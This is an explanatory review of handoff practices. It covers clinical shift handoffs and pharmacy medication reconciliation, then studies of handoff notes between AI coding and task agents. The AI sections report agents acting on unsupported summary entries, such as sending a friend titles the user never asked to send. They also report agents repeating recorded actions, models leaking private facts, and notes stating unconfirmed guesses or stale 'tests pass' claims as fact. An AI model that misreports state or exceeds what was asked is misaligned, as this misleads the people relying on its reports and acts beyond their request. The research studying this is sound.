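The evidence for the two formats differs less than their ratings suggest. Based on study design alone, the reviewers also rated the I-PASS evidence low. They raised it one level, partly because there are good theoretical reasons to expect a benefit and partly because similar methods work in fields such as aviation. Those are fair reasons to think that I-PASS has some effect, but they give little indication of its size. AHRQ notes that almost all the evidence of benefit for patients comes from the developers, while better-designed studies elsewhere more often found no benefit.

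*Physician inpatient handoffs* (Allen-Dicker, Kerwin and colleagues, 2024) covers all kinds of changes to handoffs between hospital doctors and reaches a less favorable conclusion, describing the literature as mixed.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse events | 16 | 3 |
| Medical errors | 7 | 3 |
| Length of stay | 7 | 3 |
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |

A count like this doesn't distinguish studies with too few patients to detect a real benefit from studies of programmes that don't work. Still, 3 out of 16 is a poor record for the outcome that matters most to patients, and only six of the 42 studies in the review were randomised.

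### Is it the form or the training?

The nine hospitals introduced the format, the workshop, the feedback and the campaign together, so it's unclear which of them contributed to the drop in errors. That makes it harder for a hospital manager to choose between a cheap template and an expensive training programme.

The rollout to orthopaedic teams in Boston was close to a test of the template alone, because it included no simulation programme and no systematic coaching of spoken handoffs. The teams received an email telling them to start using the template, with detailed instructions, and the head of the department backed it. They then got reminders, polite messages if they didn't comply, and a short introduction for newcomers. Eighteen months later, eight of nine items in the written handoffs had improved significantly. Staff had asked for two of these items themselves, the plans for antibiotics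 and for blood thinners, because colleagues kept leaving out the doses and how long to continue.

So a template and repeated reminders are enough to get fuller notes, and the improvement lasts. But doctors filled in the contingency plan less and less over time. Perhaps they didn't know what to write, or perhaps most patients recovering from a planned operation don't need one.

Stenquist and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium between 1,012 patients from before the change and 972 from after it. They suggest that the programme may have been too limited to help patients, or the study too small to detect a benefit. They couldn't afford to copy the nine-hospital study, in which trained nurses read every record and order on the unit seven days a week.

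There is some evidence that training matters. Allen-Dicker and colleagues found that studies which combined a change in structure with education reported significant improvements more often. But only about four of the 42 studies (9%) did both, and hospitals that do both may also be more committed to safety in general.

The Argentine units had the format and most of the training, but harm didn't fall, so the two together aren't enough everywhere. To separate their effects, researchers would need to assign wards to the template alone, the training alone, both or neither, then count errors as carefully as at the nine hospitals. None of the trials AHRQ found did this. Until one does, the most reasonable guess is that the template accounts for most of the gain in completeness, and that the spoken part, especially the synthesis, needs practice and someone observing.

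### Complete notes can still be wrong

Most of the improvements in handoff quality are in completeness. An observer ticks a box for each item the handoff includes, such as an illness severity or an action list, so a handoff that calls a dying patient stable still gets the tick for illness severity. Stenquist and colleagues, who took this method from the nine-hospital study, say it can't measure whether a handoff is accurate. A printed structured sheet also goes out of date as quickly as any other printed sheet.

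A form can even make some omissions more likely. Researchers who pooled studies of handoff protocols listed 34 negative effects, 12 of which were errors from missing information. Staff sometimes passed on only what the protocol required. The man with pneumonia may have a daughter flying in tonight to decide about his treatment, but I-PASS has no heading for this information.

PSNet's *So many ways to be wrong* summarises a study of patients moving from the operating room to intensive care, which compared what staff said with what was true. Both accuracy and completeness improved after staff began using a structured handoff. This is encouraging, but it is only one before-and-after study, and in this kind of handoff the patient arrives along with the information. Orenstein and colleagues examined handoff documents that already followed the I-PASS format, and some still differed dangerously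 from the official transfer notes.

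## Does medication reconciliation reduce errors?

In medication reconciliation, staff check that a patient's medication information is both correct and complete. When trained pharmacy staff do this, far fewer errors remain in the orders. Whether fewer patients come to harm is much less certain, and most trials were too small to tell.

### One patient's list, step by step

Suppose the man with pneumonia arrived with a printed medication list from his family doctor's clinic, and the admitting doctor wrote his orders from it. A pharmacy technician now reconciles those orders.

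1. The technician builds a best possible medication history, a list drawn from at least two sources, usually including an interview. Here the sources are the man himself, the bottles his wife brought in and the pharmacy's refill records. Where they disagree, the technician asks him about the difference.
2. The technician compares this history with the doctor's orders, line by line.
3. Each difference is either intended, meaning that the doctor had a medical reason for it, or unintended.
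4. The doctor corrects the unintended differences and writes down the reasons for the intended ones.
5. The corrected list goes with the man to the ward, and later to his home and his family doctor.

| Medicine | Clinic's list | What he takes | Doctor's orders | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atorvastatin (cholesterol) | 40 mg | 40 mg | 40 mg | None |
| Ramipril (blood pressure) | 5 mg | 5 mg | Not ordered | Intended, because his kidneys are worse |
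| Bisoprolol (heart rate) | 5 mg | 2.5 mg | 5 mg | Unintended, wrong dose |
| Apixaban (prevents clots) | Not listed | 5 mg twice a day | Not ordered | Unintended, omission |
| Amitriptyline (nerve pain) | 10 mg | Nothing since spring | 10 mg | Unintended, he stopped taking it |

A heart specialist halved the bisoprolol and started the apixaban three weeks ago, but the clinic hasn't updated its list. If the technician had skipped the first step and compared the orders with the clinic's list, the only difference would have been the ramipril, which the doctor changed on purpose. The technician would have missed all three mistakes because the orders and the clinic's list agree on them.

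The sources have to be independent for this to work, and a clinic's list may well have been copied from an old discharge letter, or the reverse. *Medications at Transitions and Clinical Handoffs (MATCH)* (Noskin, Baker and colleagues, 2024) points out that each source also has blind spots. Patients forget things or don't admit to skipping doses. Some use several pharmacies, so no single pharmacy has a complete record. Medicines bought without a prescription may not appear in any record.

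The written reason in step 4 is easy to neglect. If the doctor doesn't record why the ramipril is missing, a colleague may think it was left off by mistake and restart it. *Improving the Use of Medicines Reconciliation Information in Inpatient Prescribing*, a project on a ward for elderly patients, describes this difficulty in telling deliberate changes from omissions. The Joint Commission's five steps, listed in *Effectiveness of digital platform in reducing unintentional medication discrepancies*, divide the work slightly differently but also end with giving the new list to the patient and the next clinicians.

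The interview needn't take long. In *Impact of pharmacy-led medication reconciliation on admission to internal medicine service* (Karaoui, Chamoun and colleagues, 2019), student pharmacists took medication histories for 204 patients at two hospitals in Beirut. Each history took between 3 and 35 minutes, with an average of 11. The students spoke to the patient in 70% of cases, spoke to a relative in 57%, and looked at the bottles or boxes in 56%. Everything matched for 94 patients, 16 had only intended differences, and the other 94 had at least one unintended discrepancy.

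Finding a discrepancy doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. The doctors in Beirut rejected a quarter of the pharmacists' recommendations. Some of those rejections may have been reasonable, since 28% of the discrepancies concerned dietary supplements and the researchers judged 63% of all discrepancies clinically insignificant.

### Most errors begin in the history

Cornish, Knowles and colleagues (2005), in *Unintended medication discrepancies at the time of hospital admission*, interviewed 151 patients in Ontario who regularly took at least four prescription medicines, and compared the results with the doctors' admission orders. They found at least one unintended discrepancy for 81 patients (53.6%). The most common was omitting a medicine the patient took regularly. About 39% of the discrepancies could have caused moderate to severe discomfort or worsened the patient's condition. Ordering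 software is unlikely to help, because a missing order can't trigger a dose warning.

The rate was lower at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago. *Results of the Medications at Transitions and Clinical Handoffs (MATCH) study* (Gleason, McDaniel and colleagues, 2010) reports order errors in 36% of 651 patients there. The study used a stricter definition, counting a discrepancy as an error only if the doctor changed the order after a pharmacist raised it. The researchers rated 12% of these errors as potentially harmful if undetected.

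This hospital already had medication reconciliation when study pharmacists found the 36%. Noskin and colleagues, who ran the project, write that the hospital had introduced a single shared history for each patient and made the admitting doctor responsible for reconciling it with the orders. Nurses and pharmacists could help when needed.

Gleason and colleagues also found that 85% of the patients with an order error had errors that originated in the medication history. The doctor had written down a wrong list and then ordered what was on it.

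An earlier study of 180 patients had a similar result. *Medication Reconciliation at Discharge from Hospital*, a review, reports that 72% of the potentially harmful errors in that study came from mistakes in taking the history. Most of the rest occurred when the doctor had the right history but made a mistake writing the discharge orders. So a hospital that only compared its orders with its own histories could have caught, at best, a little over a quarter of these errors. An agent has the same problem if it checks the claim "payment tests pass" against Monday's test output, which may be out of date.

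In the study of 180 patients, three quarters of the dangerous errors were in discharge orders, although most had originated in the first hours of the stay. Rita Shane, a pharmacist at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, told Relias Media that pharmacists catch many of the worst errors, but a wrong entry can survive if the drug and dose look ordinary. The discharge prescription and later orders by other doctors can then be based on that entry.

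Emergency departments are a particularly bad place to take a history. *REAMINAS* lists some reasons: the staff are under stress, the patient may be too ill to answer, and nobody can reach the family doctor at night or on a weekend.

### Getting the history right before the orders

Shane's hospital tried to stop the errors at admission. *Improving admission medication reconciliation with pharmacists or pharmacy technicians* (Pevnick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial there with 306 patients. A pharmacist took the medication history in the emergency department for one group, and a pharmacy technician took it for another. The third group had usual care from doctors and nurses.

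The pharmacy staff tried to finish the medication history before the doctor began, because electronic records let a doctor turn a history into orders with a few clicks. That way, nobody had to persuade a busy doctor to go back and make changes. The next day, an expert pharmacist took a more thorough history and counted the errors in the original one.

| Average per patient | Usual care | Pharmacist | Technician |
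|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the history | 8.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Order errors resulting from them | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Serious or life-threatening order errors affected 59% of patients in usual care and 16% of patients in the two groups, combined, where pharmacy staff took the medication history. This means pharmacy staff spared about one patient such an error for every 2.3 whose history they took, a very large effect by the standards of hospital research.

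Eight errors per patient is not typical, because the researchers selected people with complicated medication, who took 15 medicines on average. The expert pharmacists knew which group each patient was in, and started from the history already on file. That probably favours the pharmacy groups a little, because two people following the same method are likely to miss the same things, but it could hardly explain a fall of more than 80%.

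The technicians, who had no pharmacist's degree, did as well as the pharmacists. They had 8 to 16 hours of teaching, watched an expert take at least five histories, and then took at least five under supervision. A pharmacist also reviewed every history they took before entering it in the record. Good results seem to depend on a trained person with a method and enough time to use it.

We can't tell from the trial which of those matters most, because it didn't include a group of doctors with the same training and a free half-hour per patient. Doctors admitting patients rarely have that half-hour. In the study of 180 patients, histories taken by interns were more likely to contain dangerous errors, and Noskin and colleagues note that doctors and nurses typically get little formal teaching in how to take a history.

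The obvious objection to using pharmacists is cost. Before the Chicago project, they took only about 5% of medication histories at most American hospitals. Technicians are cheaper, and Shane cites other hospitals' experience that employing them is more cost-effective than having nurses spend over 40 minutes on a history.

### From five hospitals to eighteen

A trial at one committed hospital doesn't show that others can do the same. The MARQUIS studies were attempts to spread reconciliation more widely. In the first, *Effects of a multifaceted medication reconciliation quality improvement intervention on patient safety* (2018), five American hospitals received a toolkit of 11 practices and advice from an experienced doctor, and each chose what to adopt. One hospital adopted none of the practices, and three of the other four reduced their total number of discrepancies.

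*An On-Treatment Analysis of the MARQUIS Study* examined which practices had helped. Harmful discrepancies became less common where hospitals defined who was responsible for what, trained staff, or hired people to reconcile medicines at discharge. They became more common with two other practices. The five hospitals adopted different practices at different times, so the study can't establish cause, but its results are a reason not to assume that every sensible-looking change is harmless.

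The second study ran at 18 hospitals in the United States and Canada from 2016 to 2018. Schnipper, Reyes Nieva and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of a Medication Reconciliation Toolkit to Improve Patient Safety (MARQUIS2)*, report results from the 17 that collected enough data. This time the toolkit had 17 components, staff practised on simulated patients, and there was more emphasis on pharmacy technicians. At each hospital, a study pharmacist took a thorough medication history from a random sample of patients, about one per weekday, and compared it with their admission and discharge orders.

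Unintended discrepancies fell from 2.85 per patient to 0.98. The study had no control group, so it compared the trend after the programme began with the trend before it, and found that discrepancies fell by an extra 5% a month. That compounds to about 60% over 18 months ($0.95^{18} \approx 0.40$), so the earlier trend explains little of the improvement.

The most useful result concerns two kinds of change that hospitals often confuse. Some parts of the programme changed the hospital, such as better software, clearer responsibilities and training courses. Others reached an individual patient, for example when a trained person took that patient's history or reconciled the discharge orders. The result compares how many discrepancies patients had with and without this individual attention.

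| Months of the programme | No individual attention | At least one individual step |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 2.34 | 1.36 |
| 7–12 | 2.36 | 1.25 |
| 13–18 | 2.69 | 0.93 |

Schnipper and colleagues tested whether system-wide changes helped patients who got no individual attention. They found no significant improvement, even though hospitals went from about two such changes each to about eight. The policies and software may still have helped the staff who did see patients, since the gap between the two columns grew as hospitals adopted more of these changes.

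Staff didn't choose patients for this attention at random, so some of the gap may come from differences between the patients who got it and those who didn't. The true benefit would be larger than the table suggests if staff gave priority to the most complicated cases, and smaller if they mostly reached the patients who were easiest to interview.

The headline figure of 0.98 discrepancies per patient describes the very end of the programme and probably makes its later months look better than they were. By the last six months, about 60% of patients were getting individual attention, and weighting the table's bottom row accordingly gives an average of roughly 1.6 discrepancies per patient. The two figures come from different calculations and needn't match. The hospitals were also keen to take part, since the researchers had picked them from 72 applicants.

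### Fewer discrepancies, but is there less harm?

A discrepancy is an error in the medication record that may or may not harm the patient, and there is much less evidence about harm. Cochrane's *What interventions improve the accuracy and continuity of medication lists*, a review by Redmond and colleagues, included 25 randomised trials published up to January 2018. Pharmacists did the reconciling in 23 of them. A risk ratio of 0.53 in the table means the outcome was 47% less common with reconciliation.

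| Outcome | Trials | Patients | Risk relative to usual care (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one discrepancy | 20 | 4,629 | 0.53 (0.42 to 0.67) | Very low |
| Preventable harm from medicines | 3 | 1,253 | 0.37 (0.09 to 1.57) | Very low |
| Any harm from medicines | 4 | 1,363 | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.30) | Low |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 1,206 | 0.72 (0.44 to 1.18) | Moderate |

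Cochrane treats even the first row as uncertain. That seems too cautious about the direction of the effect, though its size is open to debate. *The impact of pharmacists-led medicines reconciliation on healthcare outcomes in secondary care* (Cheema, Alhomoud and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 trials and got almost the same figure, 0.58. The differences in the Los Angeles trial are also far too big to be due to chance.

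In the other rows, the interval for preventable harm runs from a fall of 91% to a rise of 57%, so reconciliation could prevent most of this harm or increase it substantially. Cochrane concludes that reconciliation probably makes little or no difference to readmissions, but it would be more accurate to call that result inconclusive, because the interval includes a fall of more than half.

*Effectiveness of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation on medication errors at hospital discharge* (Jošt, Kerec Kos et al., 2024) compared one ward of a Slovenian hospital, where pharmacists routinely reconciled medicines, with four wards where they didn't. Clinically important errors at discharge affected 9.3% of patients on the first ward and 61.9% on the others. Yet in the following 30 days, 33.9% of patients from the first ward needed unplanned care or died, compared with 27.8% from the others, a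 difference that could easily be due to chance.

Jošt and colleagues assigned patients by ward, not at random. Of the reconciled patients, 90% had come in with an acute illness, compared with 61% of the others, which may have made the reconciled patients' later outcomes look worse. The pandemic also stopped the study at about half its planned size. The fall in errors slightly overstates the improvement in prescribing, because an intended change counted as an error if the discharge letter didn't give the reason. Some of the fall came from pharmacists explaining changes better, which is useful but isn't the same as correcting a wrong drug.

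Medication reconciliation greatly reduces errors but hardly reduces readmissions, partly because most discrepancies are harmless. *Medication reconciliation during transitions of care as a patient safety strategy*, a review of 18 studies, found that most had no clinical significance. Many also never reach the patient. In Los Angeles, only 41% of the errors in medication histories clearly led to a wrong order.

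Patients also return to hospital for many reasons besides medicines. Jošt and colleagues cite estimates that one readmission in five is related to medication, and that about 40% of those are preventable. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients return within a month. Then 20 of these readmissions would be related to medication, and 8 of those would be preventable. Perfect reconciliation could therefore at most reduce readmissions from 10% to 9.2%. A trial would need about 21,000 patients in each group to detect a difference that small reliably, but the trials in Cochrane's readmission row had 1,206 patients in total.

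Karaoui and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 17 studies in which readmissions were 19% lower with pharmacist-led reconciliation. If no more than 8% of readmissions are preventable medication problems, correcting medication lists can't have produced the whole reduction. Some programmes also include counselling and phone calls after discharge, which may catch other problems, and weaker study designs can exaggerate effects. The review of 18 studies concluded that reconciliation alone probably doesn't reduce hospital use, but that it may do so as part of a larger effort to improve the move from hospital to home.

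Harm from medicines is a fairer test than readmission because reconciliation affects it more directly. In a randomised trial in Oman, also cited by Karaoui and colleagues, preventable harm from medicines fell from 16% to 9.1% when staff reconciled medicines at admission and discharge. An earlier study by Jošt's group found that about a fifth of unintended discrepancies at admission led to harm, even during a short stay. Removing most of those discrepancies would therefore probably help some patients, but the trials that could confirm this are few and small.

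### What software adds

*Impact of electronic medication reconciliation interventions on medication discrepancies at hospital transitions* (Mekonnen, Abebe and colleagues, 2016) reviewed ten studies of electronic tools, which typically assemble a list from existing records and show it next to the orders. With the tools, the share of medicines with an unintended discrepancy fell by 45%. Neither the share of patients with at least one discrepancy nor the average number of discrepancies per patient fell significantly.

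Those results can all be true. If ten patients have two errors each and a tool removes one from each, half the errors are gone but all ten patients still have one. Something like this happened at a Spanish hospital in the review, where the share of medicines with a discrepancy fell from 10.6% to 6.6% but the share of patients affected fell only from 40.2% to 38.1%. The pooled results also come from different sets of studies, so they need not match closely.

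Results varied widely between studies. One large American hospital added an electronic process with reminders and reported that the share of patients with a discrepancy fell from 20% to 1.4%, but Mekonnen and colleagues judged that study to be at serious risk of bias. A study of patients moving from nursing homes to hospital found no difference between those with and without an electronic record. In the only randomised trial, potentially harmful discrepancies fell moderately, from 1.44 to 1.05 per patient, but the programme also reorganised the staff's work.

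The tools mainly reduced omissions, which makes sense because software is good at flagging a drug in an old record that has no matching order. But nobody has recorded that the man with pneumonia stopped his amitriptyline in spring, so the software can't detect it.

### Which patients to check

A hospital that can't take a careful medication history from every patient has to choose who gets one. The most consistent guide is the number of medicines a patient takes, since a longer list has more entries that can be wrong. In three of the studies, each additional medicine raised the odds of an error, by 11% in Beirut, 17% in Slovenia and 21% in Chicago. At those rates, five more medicines would multiply the odds by between 1.7 and 2.6. The studies measured somewhat different outcomes. The Chicago study, for example, counted only errors that could cause harm or require extra monitoring.

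In Chicago, patients aged 65 or over had about twice the odds of a significant error. Patients who brought a written medication list had about a third of the odds of those who didn't, so asking people to carry one may be among the cheapest measures available. Bringing the bottles seemed to help too, although that result could be due to chance. The researchers expected patients with poor health literacy to have more errors, but found no significant difference among the 125 they tested.

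Pevnick and colleagues used broader criteria. Patients qualified if they took ten or more long-term prescription medicines, came from a nursing facility, had a history of heart attack, heart failure or a transplant, or took a drug that is dangerous at the wrong dose, such as insulin or a blood thinner. The last criterion concerns how much harm an error could do rather than how likely one is. For example, someone who takes only a blood thinner and a vitamin has a short medication list, but an error involving the blood thinner could be fatal.

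Checking only the riskiest patients yields more benefit per hour of work, but it also makes trial results look better than what a hospital would see if it checked everyone. The large effect in Los Angeles applies to people taking 15 medicines, not to a healthy 30-year-old with a broken wrist.

### When reconciliation becomes a box to tick

After the Joint Commission made reconciliation a safety goal, hospitals had to show that they were doing it. The easiest way is to tick a box marked "medications reconciled" in the electronic record. Schnipper and colleagues mention reports of hospitals that met the requirement this way without making patients any safer.

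Some doctors who tick the medication reconciliation box will have interviewed the patient and phoned the pharmacy, while others will have glanced at the list already on the screen and found nothing strange. The tick is a status claim that doesn't show the evidence behind it, so the record looks the same in both cases. The tick may do harm if the next doctor reads it as a reason not to ask.

There is no reliable count of how often this happens, but the results from Chicago and MARQUIS2 suggest that it isn't rare. At one hospital, a formal process with a responsible doctor left errors in more than a third of patients. At seventeen others, the system-wide changes had no measurable benefit for patients who weren't seen by a trained person. A correct history also doesn't guarantee correct orders. *Improving the Use of Medicines Reconciliation Information in Inpatient Prescribing* points out that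 clinicians still have to transfer the reconciled list to the prescription.

Counting ticked boxes can't reveal any of this, because a careless hospital may have as many as a careful one. The MARQUIS hospitals used a better measure, on which a hospital can score well only if its orders match what patients take. Each month, their study pharmacists took fresh medication histories from about 22 randomly chosen patients and counted the errors that remained in the orders. The Leapfrog Group, which collects safety data from American hospitals, now uses the same method to measure discrepancies at hundreds of them.

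## Do structured handoff notes help agents?

Structured formats made hospital handoffs more complete, but their effect on patients is uncertain. For AI agents, a note of almost any kind clearly saves the successor a lot of work, but whether fixed fields improve on a plain summary depends on the task and on the model reading the note. None of the four main studies planted a false status claim in a note, so their evidence about stale claims is indirect.

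### What a note saves

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki started an agent on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that uses hidden tests to check each repair. They stopped the agent after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result and, in 31 of the tasks, after its first edit following a failed test, which gave them 181 half-finished projects.

The first agent always ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. The successor ran on the same model, on Gemma, or on Devstral. It always received the files as the first agent had left them. Depending on the condition, it also received the full trace of commands and results, a prose summary, a structured note, or nothing more. Each cell below gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of steps, where each command and each result counts as a step.

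| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4%, 99 steps | 42.5%, 49 steps | 34.3%, 175 steps |
| Files and full trace | 52.5%, 41 steps | 49.2%, 21 steps | 49.2%, 73 steps |
| Files and prose summary | 51.4%, 53 steps | 44.2%, 33 steps | 43.6%, 123 steps |
| Files and structured note | 50.8%, 55 steps | 43.6%, 39 steps | 44.8%, 125 steps |

Giving successor agents some history, in any form, cut their median number of steps by 20% to 59%. Those with only the files spent steps inspecting the changes and rerunning tests that their predecessor had already run.

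The gains in tasks solved were smaller. The full trace raised the solved rate significantly for all three successors, though the gains for Qwen and Gemma were barely significant. The two kinds of note raised it significantly only for Devstral.

Much of Devstral's gain came from leaving finished work alone. In 61 of the 181 projects, the predecessor had already produced a working repair when it was interrupted. Devstral ended with a working repair in 47 of those 61 when it received only the files, and in 60 when it also received a summary. That difference of 13 accounts for most of the 17 extra tasks it solved with a summary. A correct claim that something works helps by keeping the successor from breaking it. A false one would presumably make the successor stop too early, but KC and Budathoki didn't test that.

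### The fields of a structured note

The structured note in *Handoff Debt* has 14 fields. Software fills in seven of them from the logs and the saved files:

- whether the project's files have changed
- which source files changed
- other files the agent left behind, such as scratch files
- the test outcome after the latest change to the source code
- the latest test command
- the evidence from that test
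- a label for the state of the work, such as "unresolved; needs completion"

A model on the predecessor's side writes the other seven:

- its understanding of the problem
- the work completed
- the evidence it observed
- failures and error messages
- what remains uncertain
- what the successor may need to undo
- the recommended next action

The fourth field is the most useful for a claim like "payment tests pass", because it connects the result to a particular state of the code. If session 2 had left such a note after upgrading the library, session 3 could have seen that nobody had run the payment tests since. This would work only if the software counted the upgrade as a change to the source code, and it might not, since an upgrade often changes just a list of dependencies.

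A fixed set of fields can also lose information. In one task, successors with the trace or the summary fixed the bug, but the successor with the structured note failed because the note didn't make clear whether the tests had passed. In another, only the successor with the structured note fixed the bug. That note identified the bug, the relevant test and the predecessor's doubts about its own partial repair.

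In this study, structuring the handoff note made no measurable difference to whether the successor solved the task. Across all 181 projects, each successor's success rate with the structured note was within about one percentage point of its rate with the prose summary.

### Structure against prose at equal length

A longer note can hold more information, so a fair test of structure has to keep length constant. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) did this with HSC-Bench, a set of 1,039 tasks. In 300 of them, the receiving model has to find the code relevant to a software issue. In the other 739, which are synthetic, it continues a conversation, an order-handling job or a progress report on coding work.

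GPT-4.1 wrote the structured notes, which listed facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. The main alternative was the end of the history, copied word for word and cut to the same number of tokens as the notes. Each of the 739 tasks had between 8 and 17 criteria, and the table gives the share of tasks in which a model met all of them.

| Receiving model | Recent transcript | Structured note | Full history |
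|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.0% | 47.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.7% | 47.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 30.7% | 42.9% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 42.2% |

All six models did better with the structured note than with the recent transcript, and better still with the full history. The note's main advantage over the recent transcript is that it covers the whole history. In the code-finding tasks, it kept 93% of the relevant file locations that the predecessor had come across, compared with 13% for the recent transcript.

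Comparing structured notes with prose summaries is a better test of structure itself. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4, which passed 42.8% of tasks with a summary, fewer than with the recent transcript. But 284 of the 739 summaries were cut off to fit the length limit, and for the coding reports, GPT-4.1 had the names of the required fields when it wrote the structured notes. Structure still helped modestly on the 429 tasks with neither problem, where the structured notes led the summaries by 3.0 points on a 100-point scale of criteria met, compared with 5.4 points on all tasks.

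Kimi K2's results show why a single score can mislead. With the structured note, it passed more tasks completely, but its average score fell from 82.8 to 79.5. It improved on conversations and got much worse at handling orders. The benefit also depends on the scoring rules. When Li and colleagues also required the model to report the order's status correctly in a second field, only GPT-5.4 still did better with the structured note. The other five models scored 4 to 10 points lower with it than with the recent transcript, although for four of them this could be chance.

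The coding reports included whether the tests had passed, the same claim as in the payment example. With structured notes, the models listed the detailed test results correctly 39% of the time instead of 13%. But their answers on whether the tests had passed were correct only 66% of the time, compared with 68% with the recent transcript. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 57%.

Recording an action also doesn't reliably prevent an agent from repeating it. In 19 order tasks, both the note and the transcript plainly stated that someone had already updated the customer's address. Agents updated it again in two of the 114 runs with the structured note and in none of those with the transcript. Such repeats are rare, but repeating a payment would be more serious than repeating an address change.

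Li and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 the correct final state directly, and it passed 85.3% of tasks. The full history was missing nothing, so most of GPT-5.4's failures with it came from working out the current state. An accurate enough note could in principle beat the full history, but GPT-4.1's notes were not that accurate.

### When a different model takes over

Developers often switch models partway through a task, moving to a stronger model when a cheap one is struggling or to a cheaper one once the hard part is over. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The tests used a weaker and a stronger model from each of two families: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. The second model always kept the files the first had edited. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average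 cost per task, including the first model's work.

| What the successor received | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |
| Full record | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Summary by the outgoing model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
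| Summary by the incoming model | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |

Ganz and colleagues found that having the predecessor's full record helped a weaker successor but hurt a stronger one. This is probably because the weaker model's record contains more mistaken steps, which the stronger model then follows, but they didn't measure how much of either model's record was wrong.

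The half-finished code also seems to hurt results. Opus solved 79.2% of the same tasks when it started from scratch. Throwing away Haiku's work and restarting with Opus solved more tasks than continuing from the full record, and cost $0.90 per task instead of $1.61.

This fits the *Handoff Debt* results reasonably well. Its three models were similar in size, and Devstral, which had solved the fewest tasks from the files alone, gained the most from the trace. A smaller test in *Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) also suggests this. In it, a small model explored the code and wrote a structured note for a larger one. The notes seemed to help three cheaper models and slightly hurt the strongest, but with 99 tasks the result for any one model could be chance.

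With Claude, agents solved 2 to 3 percentage points more tasks when the outgoing model wrote the summary instead of its successor, in both directions of handoff. With GPT, it made no clear difference who wrote it, so Ganz and colleagues don't draw a general conclusion. When the successor is stronger, it is cheaper to have the outgoing model write the summary, because otherwise the more expensive model has to read the whole history first.

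Telling the successor where the record came from helps little. Opus solved 69.3% of tasks with the full record alone, and 70.5% when Ganz and colleagues added a message saying that a different model had done the earlier work.

### Keeping the conditions attached to facts

Many facts in a note come with a condition, such as "not confirmed" or "for the coordinator only", which rewording can weaken. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a note's format affects how well it preserves these conditions. They wrote 36 short workplace scenarios and had three models turn them into handoff notes in five formats. A judge model then gave each condition 1 point if it was preserved, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if missing.

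| Format of the note | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Short free text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Free text, with an instruction to keep conditions | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Template with headings | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Schema with typed fields | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| One sentence of at most 25 words (extra test) | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

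The most structured format, a typed schema with separate fields for facts, conditions and local context, scored lower than the simple template on all three models. Most of this gap comes from paraphrasing, which may be harmless. If we count only conditions that were left out entirely, the template lost none and the schema lost 1% to 4%. Free text lost 11% with DeepSeek and none with the other two models.

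Tight length limits made the notes lose far more information than any choice of format did. With a limit of 25 words, the models kept nearly all the plain facts but dropped between a quarter and two fifths of the conditions. Expressions of doubt scored only 0.48 with GPT-5-mini and 0.38 with DeepSeek. In one scenario, a network fault is "probably" due to someone's home connection, "not confirmed". If the note leaves those words out, the next agent receives a guess stated as fact.

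Successors also follow a condition more reliably when the note states it explicitly. When a note included a private fact with the advice to "use discretion", GPT-5-mini revealed the fact in 44 of 48 outputs and DeepSeek in 38. When the note explicitly restricted sharing the fact, they revealed it in 2 and 1. When the researchers supplied a field listing which audiences could see each fact, neither model revealed any private facts. An agent that ran only some of the tests should therefore probably name the ones it skipped, rather than write that results "may be incomplete".

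### When a form invites made-up entries

A heading such as "next steps" prompts the model to write next steps even if nothing in the record establishes them. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 667 compaction summaries in the structured format of OpenClaw, a widely used agent system. They had a model check whether each of the 26,881 entries in the summaries had a source in the tools' output or in the previous summary.

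| Section of the summary | Entries without a source |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |

These figures are upper limits, because the checking model was strict. It also counted entries that only restated the user's request as having no source, which probably explains much of the last row. Unsupported entries still contributed to failures. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary. The tools' output did not support 22 of those entries and contradicted 3.

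In one case, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became a to-do to send the friend the movie list, so the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Automatically deleting entries without a source raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. Entries with a source stayed exactly as the model had written them.

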